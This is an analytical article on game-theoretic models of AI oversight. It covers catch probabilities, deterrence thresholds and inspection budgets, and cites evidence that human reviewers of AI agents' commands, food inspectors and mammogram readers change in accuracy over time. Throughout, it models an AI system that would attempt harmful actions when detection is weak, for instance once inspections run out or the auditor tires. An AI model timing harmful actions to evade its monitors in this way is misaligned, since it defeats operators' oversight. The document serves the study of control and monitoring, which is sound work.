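# Catch probabilities that change over time and with workload in game models of AI oversight

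## The audit game with a fixed catch probability

An audit game is a mathematical model of oversight. An AI system that might act against its operators does some work for them, and an auditor, either a person or an automated checker, reviews part of that work and can stop what looks harmful. The model relates the auditor's chance of catching a harmful action to how likely the deployment is to pass without undetected harm and how much useful work gets done. In the simplest version, the chance of a catch is fixed.

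The mathematics comes from inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew up around arms control in the 1960s. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define an inspection game as a model in which one party verifies that another keeps to agreed rules. The other party may gain by breaking them, and the inspector has resources for only partial verification. Examples include nuclear safeguards, financial audits, customs patrols and ticket checks on trains. Quality control is not an inspection game, because its faults occur at random. An AI system's ordinary mistakes can be treated as a quality control problem. A system that might take the review process into account when choosing its actions needs a game model, because the amount of inspection then affects how often violations occur.

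### Coverage, accuracy and the two kinds of error

The catch probability, p, is the chance that the auditor stops a given harmful action. It equals c × q, where coverage (c) is the chance that a harmful action reaches the auditor and accuracy (q) is the chance that the auditor recognises a harmful action that reaches it. If four in five harmful actions reach the auditor, and the auditor recognises nine in ten of those, then p = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other 28% of harmful actions escape, 20% because they never reach the auditor and 8% because the auditor judges them harmless.

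Inspection theorists often combine coverage and accuracy into one probability. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) uses a single detection probability, p, which can mean either that the inspector examines everybody imperfectly or that the inspector examines a fraction of the population perfectly. The choice of interpretation doesn't affect the results while p stays fixed. It matters once coverage or accuracy changes, because operators can set coverage, whereas accuracy is a property of the auditor that has to be measured.

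An inspector can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector starts from the hypothesis that the other party has complied and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Wrongly rejecting it is a false alarm, or error of the first kind. Failing to reject it after a violation is a missed violation, or error of the second kind, and its probability is one minus the accuracy. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that lowering the false-alarm probability towards zero generally raises the probability of a miss towards one.

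In AI oversight, the false-positive rate (f) is the share of harmless actions that a filter flags for review. If a system takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and f = 0.05, the auditor has to review 500 of them. This load doesn't affect accuracy while q is constant.

Safety is the probability that no harmful action passes undetected in the period considered. If the system makes at most one attempt in that period, with probability a, safety is 1 − a(1 − p). With p = 0.72, safety is 0.72 if an attempt is certain and 0.972 if the probability of an attempt is 0.1. Usefulness is the harmless work completed, relative to the same system running without review. If the operators discard every flagged action, usefulness is 1 − f, or 0.95 here. If review only delays flagged harmless actions, and the delay reduces their value by a fraction d, usefulness is 1 − fd. A more sensitive filter usually raises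 both c and f, which increases safety but reduces usefulness.

The difficult term is a, the chance of an attempt. One approach is to assume the worst. In many of their models, Avenhaus and Krieger suppose that the inspected party will break the rules. This lets them work with technical quantities alone and avoid payoffs, which they say can often be estimated only very roughly or not at all. In the audit game, this assumption means setting a = 1, which makes safety equal to p. The other approach is to derive a from the incentives.

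### The deterrence threshold

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a minimal example. Each cell shows the individual's payoff, then the inspector's.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the individual complies, and the inspector would rather stop because there are no violations to catch. Once the inspector stops, the individual gets 2 from violating and does so, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium has both players randomising. The inspector inspects with probability 2/3, which makes violating worth as much as complying (−1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 0). The individual violates with probability 1/4, which makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

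The audit game has the same form. Let B be what the system gains from an undetected harmful action and L what it loses if the auditor catches it, both relative to complying, which pays zero. Acting then has an expected value of

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L),

and this is positive exactly when p is below B/(B + L). That ratio is the deterrence threshold. With B = 3 and L = 2 it is 0.6. At p = 0.72 an attempt is worth −0.6 to the system, and at p = 0.5 it is worth +0.5. Kolokoltsov and colleagues reach the same point from the inspector's side: their equilibrium inspection rate, multiplied by the chance that an inspection succeeds, equals B/(B + L).

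The coverage needed for deterrence is therefore the threshold divided by the accuracy. An auditor with q = 0.9 has to review two thirds of harmful actions, and one with q = 0.75 has to review four fifths. At q = 0.6 the auditor must review all of them, and below that no amount of review deters. Kolokoltsov and colleagues rule out this last case with a customary restriction on the payoffs, which ensures that a violator who faces an inspection expects to lose by it. The restriction is harmless if the accuracy has been measured and stays constant, but it is a substantial assumption if the accuracy can fall.

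Avenhaus and Krieger derive the same condition for a violator who must choose one of many periods in advance, with no false alarms, and apply it to a museum. A twelve-hour night shift has 48 periods if a theft takes a quarter of an hour. If a thief who is caught loses three times what the theft would bring, and the guard never misses a theft during a round, the threshold is 1/4 and twelve rounds are enough, about one an hour. By the same formula, a guard who notices a theft only half the time needs 24 rounds, and one who notices a quarter of the time needs 48, one in every period.

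The threshold's reliability depends partly on who moves first. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that when both sides choose at once, each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the opponent's payoffs. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the frequency of inspection but leaves the frequency of violations unchanged, a counterintuitive result that Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit to Tsebelis. The result also assumes that players are perfectly rational and randomise deliberately, which is a strong assumption for either side.

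The oddity goes away if the inspector can commit to a randomised schedule and announce it before the other party responds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) calls this inspector leadership. At the threshold, the other party is indifferent between complying and violating, and even slightly more coverage makes complying strictly better. Operators who fix a review policy before deployment and stick to it are in roughly this position. A catch probability above B/(B + L) then does mean no attempts, provided the system weighs gains and losses as the model supposes.

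Deterrence makes safety jump at a threshold value of p. Above the threshold, a = 0 and safety is 1. Just below it, a = 1 and safety is p, which is a little under 0.6 in the running example. Overestimating p therefore does no harm if the true value is still above the threshold, but if the true value is just below it, safety is lower by about 0.4. The threshold is also a guess. It depends only on the ratio of L to B, but halving L from 2 to 1 moves it from 0.6 to 0.75. An analyst who distrusts any estimate of what an AI system stands to gain or lose has good reason to assume a = 1.

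### Inspections spread over many periods

So far the auditor's coverage has been a fixed fraction, but many real inspectors have a fixed number of inspections instead. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who could examine only a set number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The violator can count the inspector's visits and acts at most once.

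The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if no violation occurs in either period. The violator's score is the negative of the inspector's. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are as follows.

| | Comply now | Violate now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

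The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has used the only inspection, so the violator can safely violate in the second period. The bottom-left entry is 0 because the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the violator complies. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability x, the inspector's expected payoff is −x if the violator complies in that period and 2x − 1 if the violator violates. These payoffs are equal at x = 1/3, which is the inspector's optimal probability. The violator also violates in the first period with probability 1/3, and the game is worth −1/3 to the inspector.

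Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives a 4/9 probability that a violation goes undetected, split equally between the two periods. The inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9, and the violator complies throughout with probability 4/9. Safety, the probability that no violation goes undetected, is therefore 5/9.

von Stengel solves the general game by the same device. With n periods and m inspections left, each period is a two-by-two table whose entries are the values of shorter games, and the calculation works back from the cases with known answers: no inspections left, or enough for every remaining period. For a single intended violation with a reward of 1, the value to the inspector is

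v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, and b is the penalty divided by the reward, or L/B. The inspector inspects now with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m). For ten periods, three inspections and b = 1, that probability is 46/176, or about 0.26. This is a little below the plain average of 0.3, since an unspent inspection goes on deterring. The violator expects to gain about 0.48.

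The inspection rate is again constant in the special case where a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty (b = 0). Every set of m periods out of n is then equally likely to be inspected, so each period has the same chance m/n of an inspection.

von Stengel also allows several intended violations with different rewards, and finds that the inspector's probabilities do not depend on how many remain. An inspector who has no idea what has already slipped past can still play the best strategy, which is fortunate, because an auditor is by definition ignorant of the misses. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. With leadership, and with the inspector preferring compliance to a caught violation, the other party complies for as long as inspections remain and violates once they have run out.

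In these games, a fixed p already gives too favourable an answer. One inspection in two periods gives an average coverage of 1/2, which equals the threshold when B = L = 1, so a violator who had to pick a period in advance would expect to gain nothing. A violator who can see whether the inspection has been used expects to gain 1/3. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that this advantage persists for any number of periods and any smaller number of inspections, and that in the simultaneous game no inspection plan deters such a violator completely. The auditor here is perfect, but coverage drops to zero when the budget runs out, and the violator can choose when to act.

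von Stengel assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress, and leaves missed violations and false alarms to future work. Avenhaus and Krieger add a fixed chance of a miss. In the two-period game with B = L = 1, lowering the inspector's accuracy from 1 to 0.8 raises the violator's expected gain from 0.33 to 0.38. At an accuracy of 0.4 the gain is 0.6, and the violator's behaviour changes too: with accuracy below B/(B + L), it pays to act even in a period that is certain to bring an inspection.

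### What a constant catch probability takes for granted

Avenhaus and Krieger explicitly make the usual assumption that the error probabilities are the same for all inspections. Anyone who uses a single catch probability p in an audit game makes it too, and so accepts several claims about the auditor that are not written in the equations.

One assumption behind a fixed catch probability is that the auditor does not tire. In a worked example on spent nuclear fuel, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that an inspector who wants a detection probability of 5/6 in a single visit should check 84 seals out of 100. At five minutes a seal, this takes seven hours. Their calculation assumes that the inspector is as likely to spot a broken seal in the seventh hour as in the first. Three visits of 46 seals each, or 138 checks in all, give the same expected detection time. The single long visit is better under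 a simple cost model, but it might not be if the inspector's accuracy fell during the day.

A constant p also implies that the auditor is as likely to recognise a harmful action among 5,000 flagged items as among 50. Kolokoltsov and Yang partly relax this assumption. In their model, the detection probability rises with the resources spent on inspection, at a diminishing rate, and the inspector spreads those resources evenly over the population. This suggests that spreading a fixed budget over more items lowers the chance of detection for each, though the model has no separate term for queue length.

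The combined catch rate also depends on whether misses are independent. If one auditor misses a fifth of harmful actions and a second independently misses a fifth, the pair miss one in twenty-five, but if both miss the same fifth, the second adds nothing. Similarly, multiplying a constant p by itself for repeated attempts is valid only if one miss carries no information about the next.

Finally, treating p as constant means assuming that nothing changes between evaluation and deployment. Evaluators measure accuracy on certain cases at a certain time, and the model uses that figure indefinitely. This assumption can fail for mundane reasons, even in nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger mention that inspectors tend to seal storage casks together, which reduces the number they must check later, so the detection probability may differ from one visit to the next. In the running example, with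 coverage at 0.8 and the threshold at 0.6, the critical accuracy is 0.75. If an auditor's accuracy falls from 0.9 in evaluation to 0.74 in deployment, p falls to 0.592, and the expected value of a harmful action changes from negative to slightly positive.

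## Accuracy as a function of time

An analyst can let accuracy vary without rebuilding the audit game. The constant q becomes q(t), the accuracy at time t, and the catch probability becomes p(t) = c × q(t). Suppose that the system makes at most one attempt, and that a(t) is the probability that it does so in time slot t. Then

safety = 1 − Σ a(t) × (1 − c × q(t)),

where the sum runs over all the slots. If q is constant, this is the earlier formula, 1 − a(1 − p), with a as the total of the a(t). If an attempt is equally likely in every slot, only the average of q(t) matters, and an analyst who uses that average as a constant gets the right answer. With any other timing the shape of the curve matters too. Deterrence also becomes a condition on every slot, since p(t) has to stay above B/(B + L) throughout.

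Psychologists call the decline of a watcher's performance with time on task the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of experiments on it and find that researchers still disagree about its nature. A tiring watcher may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking for a while. Any of these lowers q(t), but they affect harmless actions differently. An auditor who demands stronger evidence also blocks fewer harmless actions by mistake, so the deployment becomes less safe but slightly more useful. There is no such gain in usefulness if the auditor can no longer tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A curve for q(t) doesn't distinguish these cases, so an analyst who cares about usefulness also needs a curve for the auditor's false alarms.

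### Four families of curve

The simplest decay curve is a straight line. Over a period of length T, accuracy falls from q₀ to q₁ at a constant rate:

q(t) = q₀ − (q₀ − q₁) × t/T.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use this form for a simulated person who judges tweets for hate speech, with accuracy falling from 1.0 to 0.55 over ten tweets. A line has no floor, so it gives absurd values if the period is long enough. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, avoids this in a model of a person approving an AI agent's actions. The reviewer is perfect for the first C items, then loses 0.02 of accuracy per item until it reaches 0.2:

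q(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

The reviewer therefore reaches the floor 40 items after passing capacity. Turan assumed these values rather than fitting them to human data. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* provides some experimental support for a linear trend. It reports a significant linear component in the fall of correct detections across blocks of a task, though this doesn't rule out a bend in the curve.

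Exponential decline is fast at first and slows as accuracy approaches a floor, q_min:

q(t) = q_min + (q₀ − q_min) × exp(−t/τ).

The time constant τ sets how fast accuracy falls. After a time τ, 37% of the initial gap above the floor remains, and half the gap is gone after 0.69τ. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* surveys earlier research and reports that the decrement typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. If the curve is exponential, a half-life of 15 minutes implies a τ of roughly 22 minutes, and 80% of the eventual loss has occurred by minute 35.

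A step function has three parameters: the accuracy before the change, the accuracy after it and the time of the change. It suits an auditor who abruptly disengages, or a handover from an experienced auditor to a new one. Mou and colleagues found one image annotator who was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 images and then deteriorated sharply, which is closer to a step than to a gradual decline.

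The fourth family allows for improvement before the decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed it for FALCON, a system that learns when an AI classifier should pass a case to a human expert. Accuracy rises quadratically while the expert warms up, then falls along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. If n is the number of cases the expert has handled and N is the length of the session in cases, then

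q(n) = q₀ + (q_peak − q₀) × (n/hN)², for n up to hN,

q(n) = q_min + (q_peak − q_min) / (1 + exp(k(n − mN))), for n above hN.

Here h is the fraction of the session at which accuracy peaks, m is the fraction at which the sigmoid is halfway down, and k is the steepness of the fall. In one example that Zhang and colleagues plot, accuracy starts at 0.8, peaks at 0.95 after 2.5% of the session, and then falls towards 0.5 with m = 0.5 and k = 0.09. Their simulations draw h from 0.025 to 0.1, m from 0.25 to 0.5 and k from 0.05 to 0.1. They prefer a sigmoid for complex tasks that need sustained thought, and note that accuracy on simple repetitive or vigilance tasks often decays exponentially. Which curve better describes an auditor probably depends on whether the work is more like watching a screen or reading code.

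The curve is a function of cases handled, which is equivalent to using minutes if the pace is steady. The peak and midpoint are fractions of the session, but k is a rate per case, so doubling the session length delays the fall without making it more gradual. With k = 0.1, the sigmoid takes about 44 cases to fall from 90% to 10% of its range, whatever the session length. Mou and colleagues avoid this mismatch by letting time run from 0 to 1 over the session, with a steepness of 12.

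The two pieces also don't quite meet, because the sigmoid is already below the peak where it starts. Mou and colleagues keep the gap under 0.005, but some parameter combinations within Zhang and colleagues' ranges produce a much larger gap. In a 100-case session with a peak of 1.0 at case 10, a floor of 0.6, a midpoint at case 25 and k = 0.05, accuracy drops from 1.0 to 0.87 where the pieces join.

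### The running example

Take a period of 100 equal time slots with full coverage, so that p = q, and let

q(n) = 0.5 + 0.4 × exp(−n/50),

where n is the time elapsed in slots. Accuracy starts at 0.90, averages 0.673 over the period and ends at 0.554. These values are illustrative. The half-life is about 35 slots, so if it corresponds to 15 minutes, a slot lasts 26 seconds and the whole period about 43 minutes. With five-minute slots, the same formula describes a shift of a little over eight hours in which the auditor takes nearly three hours to lose half of what there is to lose.

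Final accuracy depends much more on the floor than on the starting accuracy. Lowering the floor by 0.1 reduces final accuracy by 0.086, while lowering the starting accuracy by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.014. This is awkward for evaluators because the starting accuracy is easier to measure than the floor.

Other curves can have the same average of 0.673. A line that starts at 0.90 must end at 0.446. A step from 0.90 to 0.50 must drop after about 43 slots. A two-phase curve that starts at 0.80, peaks at 0.90 in slot 5 and falls towards 0.50 with k = 0.1 must have its midpoint near slot 44. The table gives the chance that the auditor misses a single harmful action, depending on when the action arrives.

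| Accuracy curve | Fresh (start of period) | Average over the period | Worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Exponential, 0.90 to 0.554 | 0.100 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
| Two-phase, 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.501 | 0.200 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
| Step, 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.327 | 0.500 |
| Linear, 0.90 to 0.446 | 0.100 | 0.327 | 0.554 |

(The figures 0.446 and 0.554 appear both as accuracies and as miss probabilities by a coincidence of the parameters.)

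All five auditors are equally likely to catch an action that arrives at a random moment. At each auditor's worst moment, the chance of a miss ranges from about a third to more than a half. It can be higher still. An auditor who works at 0.90 accuracy for the first 75 slots and then stops also averages about 0.673, but misses everything in the last 25. Average accuracy therefore puts no useful limit on the worst case unless the analyst also knows something about how accuracy changes over time.

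The minimum accuracy is also an incomplete summary of a curve, because it leaves out how long accuracy stays low. The linear curve falls to the lowest accuracy of the four declining curves, but it is below 0.50 only for the last 12 slots. The step curve stays at 0.50 for 57 slots.

A short trial could rank these auditors in the wrong order. Over the first 20 slots, accuracy averages 0.83 on the exponential curve, 0.85 on the linear one, 0.87 on the two-phase curve and 0.90 on the step. The exponential auditor has the lowest average over these slots but the highest accuracy at the end of the period. All four averages are also well above the true average of 0.673.

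### Resets and the sawtooth

Klein and Feltmate describe experiments from the 1940s in which Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If an auditor takes a break every R slots and each break restores all the lost accuracy, the auditor's accuracy depends only on the time since the last break. The decay curve restarts after each break, producing a sawtooth graph.

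In the running example, with one full reset after slot 50, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.647 twice, once before the reset and once after it. The reset raises average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.753. Resets every 25 slots raise the average to 0.815 and the lowest accuracy to 0.743. These figures leave out the break itself. While the auditor rests, someone else has to review the system's actions or the actions have to wait, which makes the system less useful. If the actions go ahead without review, coverage is zero during the break.

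Breaks may restore only part of the loss. In the experiment behind *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, participants watched for targets for 30 minutes, had a break and continued for another ten. Their sensitivity after the break was still significantly below that of the first ten minutes. To model this, let r be the fraction of the lost accuracy that a break restores:

accuracy after the break = accuracy before it + r × (q₀ − accuracy before it).

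With r = 0.5 and one break after slot 50, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.647, recovers to 0.774 and ends at 0.601. If the auditor continues in this way, each tooth starts a little lower than the one before, until the losses in work and the gains in rest balance. For an exponential curve, the peaks settle at

q_min + r × (q₀ − q_min) / (1 − (1 − r) × exp(−R/τ)),

which is 0.745 here, with troughs at 0.590. An analyst who assumed full resets would put those troughs at 0.647.

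Hospital data suggest a similar pattern. Mou and colleagues based their model of a radiologist's week on a study that compared trainees' preliminary reports with the final versions. Agreement generally fell during each working day and partly recovered around midday, and the recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Agreement between reports is not the same as diagnostic accuracy, and Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the swings to test their method, so this evidence supports the pattern of the swings but not their size.

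The fraction r presumably depends on the length of the break. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) asked participants in a simulated construction task to rate their mental effort during repeated periods of work and rest. Reported strain rose linearly during work and fell nonlinearly during rest. The study measured how strained people felt rather than how many errors they made, but if accuracy recovered in a similar way, along an exponential curve, a rest equal to one recovery time constant would restore 63% of the loss and a rest twice as long would restore 86%. The first minutes of a break would therefore restore the most accuracy.

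Some remedies slow the decline without restoring lost accuracy. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received regular feedback during an 18-minute task had a shallower decline in sensitivity than a control group. In the model, feedback therefore raises τ or the floor. Doubling τ from 50 to 100 gives the running example an average accuracy of 0.753 and a lowest accuracy of 0.647, the same as one full reset at the halfway point. The risk is distributed differently, however, because accuracy reaches its lowest point once with feedback and twice with a break.

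Reliability engineers have a related model for safety equipment that they test at regular intervals. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide hidden dangerous faults into those that a test can reveal and those that it can't. The probability of failure from the revealable faults drops back after every test, which gives a sawtooth curve. The other faults can remain until a real emergency exposes them or an overhaul renews the whole system, so they add a steadily rising baseline to the curve. An auditor's accuracy could behave similarly. A night's sleep restores alertness, but it doesn't restore a faded skill or update an old idea of what a harmful action looks like.

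### Sessions, months and model generations

A practical model therefore has to keep three clocks. Let s be the time since the auditor's last break, d the calendar date and v the version of the AI system under review. The exponential curve becomes

q(s, d, v) = q_min(d, v) + (q₀(d, v) − q_min(d, v)) × exp(−s/τ).

A full reset sets s back to zero and leaves d and v alone.

The first clock, s, measures minutes and hours, and most of the curves above use it. An automated checker doesn't tire, so its curve over s can be flat, but the other two clocks still apply to it.

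Over months, habits and staffing change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, using about seven months of data. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. This looks like declining scrutiny, but the study had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the code improved. A rising approval rate reflects a falling q(t) only if some of the additional approvals are mistakes.

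Accuracy can also rise over months. Mou and colleagues include a practice curve in which accuracy improves quickly at first and then more slowly: q(t) = q_∞ − (q_∞ − q₀) × t^(−c), where q_∞ is the level the learner approaches and t counts from 1. With their values of q₀ = 0.65, q_∞ = 1 and c = 0.8, accuracy reaches 0.94 by the tenth step. They apply the curve to a short sequence of tweets, but it could also describe a new auditor's first months. If a new auditor replaced an experienced one, accuracy would then drop suddenly and rise again along a practice curve.

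The slower decline in d requires a different kind of reset from rest breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several measures for human overseers, and these act on different timescales. Shifts that divide long tasks among several people let each of them rest, and so reset s. Regular exercises in doing the underlying work without AI help are meant to preserve skill, and so act on d. Rotation between tasks might affect both s and d, since it is intended to prevent fatigue as well as the uncritical acceptance that can come with long exposure to AI agents.

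On the slowest timescale, accuracy changes when developers replace one AI model with another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from pre-deployment tests at the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In the audit game, v changes in a single step on the day that operators deploy a new model, which may change the starting accuracy, the floor or both. Rest can't undo this change. If a new model lowered both values by 0.1 in the running example, a fully rested auditor would start at 0.80, and the average over 100 slots would fall from 0.673 to 0.573.

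## What has been measured about reviewers over time

The measurement closest to the audit game comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve a command before running it, so the user is the auditor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people in that role notice a dangerous command.

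### People approving an agent's commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that this was an evaluation, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

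Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and let through six that testers stopped.

Every planted command reached a tester, so these figures estimate accuracy directly. They are far below the 0.90 at which the running example starts. With accuracy this low, deterrence requires the loss from being caught to be about five times the gain from success at p = 0.17 and more than 19 times the gain at p = 0.05.

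Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing a large gap. The testers had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and a bad command couldn't harm them. Developers working on their own projects may check commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100%.

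The fall from 17% to 5% in long sessions compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who read every prompt get through fewer in an hour than those who approve without looking, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. For example, if careful testers always caught 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always caught 3%, an early group that was 64% careful and a late group that was 9% careful would catch 17% and 5% without anyone getting worse. That change in the mix is extreme, so some of the decline is probably real, but nobody can tell how much from the published figures. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group. If it contained 100 testers, a measured 5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

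Data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, though, and people who chose the automated check may have differed from those who didn't.

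In ordinary work, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. The low accuracy may therefore be due as much to the form of the prompt as to the person answering it.

The classifier's rate is flat within a session, but not necessarily over months. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks before and after a round of improvements, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that neither figure is the miss rate on real traffic.

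### Food inspectors through the working day

In real restaurant inspections, food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as their day went on. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found 3.73% fewer violations for each additional hour already spent inspecting that day, which implies 14% fewer after four hours. This supersedes the estimate in their 2017 working paper, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, of 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection of the day. The average inspection lasted 63 minutes, so the two estimates are close.

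The data cover 12,017 inspections in Alaska and two counties elsewhere in the United States. The model adjusts for the lunch period and compares visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, which removes lasting differences between strict and lenient inspectors and between clean and dirty kitchens. An analysis in the working paper indicated that inspectors weren't simply leaving the cleaner places until last.

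Part of the decline comes from shorter visits. Each hour already worked shortened the next inspection by 3.1% and reduced the number of violations cited per hour of inspection by 1.9%. Inspectors cited 5% fewer violations when a visit risked running past the usual end of their day. Those visits were also shorter, but inspectors cited violations at nearly the same rate, so Ibanez and Toffel attribute this effect to a wish to finish on time rather than to fatigue. Longer breaks during the day made no detectable difference, so the study provides no evidence that a short rest restores an inspector's accuracy.

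The decline was smaller for critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness. Reports of these fell by 2.86% an hour, a result that was only marginally significant, while reports of noncritical violations fell by 4.30%. If AI auditors behave in the same way, the drop in their total reports would overstate the loss of safety.

These figures give only the relative change in citations, because nobody knows how many violations the kitchens had. Four hours of decline at the published rate would lower an inspector's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77, or from 0.60 to 0.52. The inspectors may also have noticed some of the violations they didn't cite and let them pass. That still counts as a miss in the audit game, but more training in spotting violations wouldn't fix it.

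An inspector's recent experience also affected how many violations they cited. Each violation cited at one establishment raised the number cited at the next, unrelated one by 1.7%. If the previous establishment had clearly deteriorated since its last inspection, the next received about 8% more citations. An auditor who has just found something apparently looks harder or reports more readily. Most AI auditors will seldom have just found something, because nearly everything they review is harmless.

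What inspectors report also changes over months. Jin and Lee found that a new restaurant inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, after adjusting for differences in the inspectors' standards. They think inspectors probably pay more attention on their first visit. Rotating inspectors is therefore the relevant way to restore attention in this setting.

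### Readers of mammograms

The strongest evidence against a decline comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers can check decisions against later diagnoses. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts in England who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. The researchers counted how many cases an expert had read since the last break of at least 20 minutes, and compared the decisions with cancers found at screening or over the following three years.

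The experts' cancer detection rate did not change significantly over as many as 200 consecutive cases. Their recall rate fell steadily, from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

The researchers checked whether differences between cases or between experts could explain the pattern. In part of the data, two experts had read the same batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so the drop wasn't due to easier cases coming later. The pattern also held among sessions of at least a given length, so it didn't come from quick readers working longer. Anthropic's published figures include no such check.

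Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day and 4.7% after a shorter break, and the rate then fell again. This resembles the sawtooth pattern of a partial reset, but the breaks mainly restored the experts' willingness to recall women.

The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out a modest decline. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, this estimate implies that the odds fall by about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The data are consistent with flat accuracy, but a cautious analyst can't treat it as established.

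The data came from an earlier randomised trial, reported by Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Two readers examine every mammogram in the English programme. If both tire and follow the same order, they are least accurate for the same women, so reversing the second reader's order should spread the risk. In the trial of 1,194,147 women, the reversal had no effect. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with reversed orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the rates of recall and disagreement didn't change either. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres with systems to prevent this.

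The trial is weaker evidence about accuracy than its size suggests. Suppose each reader's accuracy falls linearly by r over a batch, the readers miss cancers independently, and one catch is enough. Reversing one reader's order then raises the share of cancers found by r²/6. Even if accuracy fell by 20 points, reversal would find only another 0.67% of cancers. About 1% of the women had cancer, so the detection rate would rise by roughly 0.007 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, far too wide to reveal such a change. The trial showed that reversing the order isn't worthwhile, but a substantial decline in accuracy could have gone undetected. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 cases. A separate analysis of the trial data is more informative about accuracy. It estimated the odds of detection at the 40th case to be 0.987 times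 those at the first, with an interval from 0.929 to 1.048.

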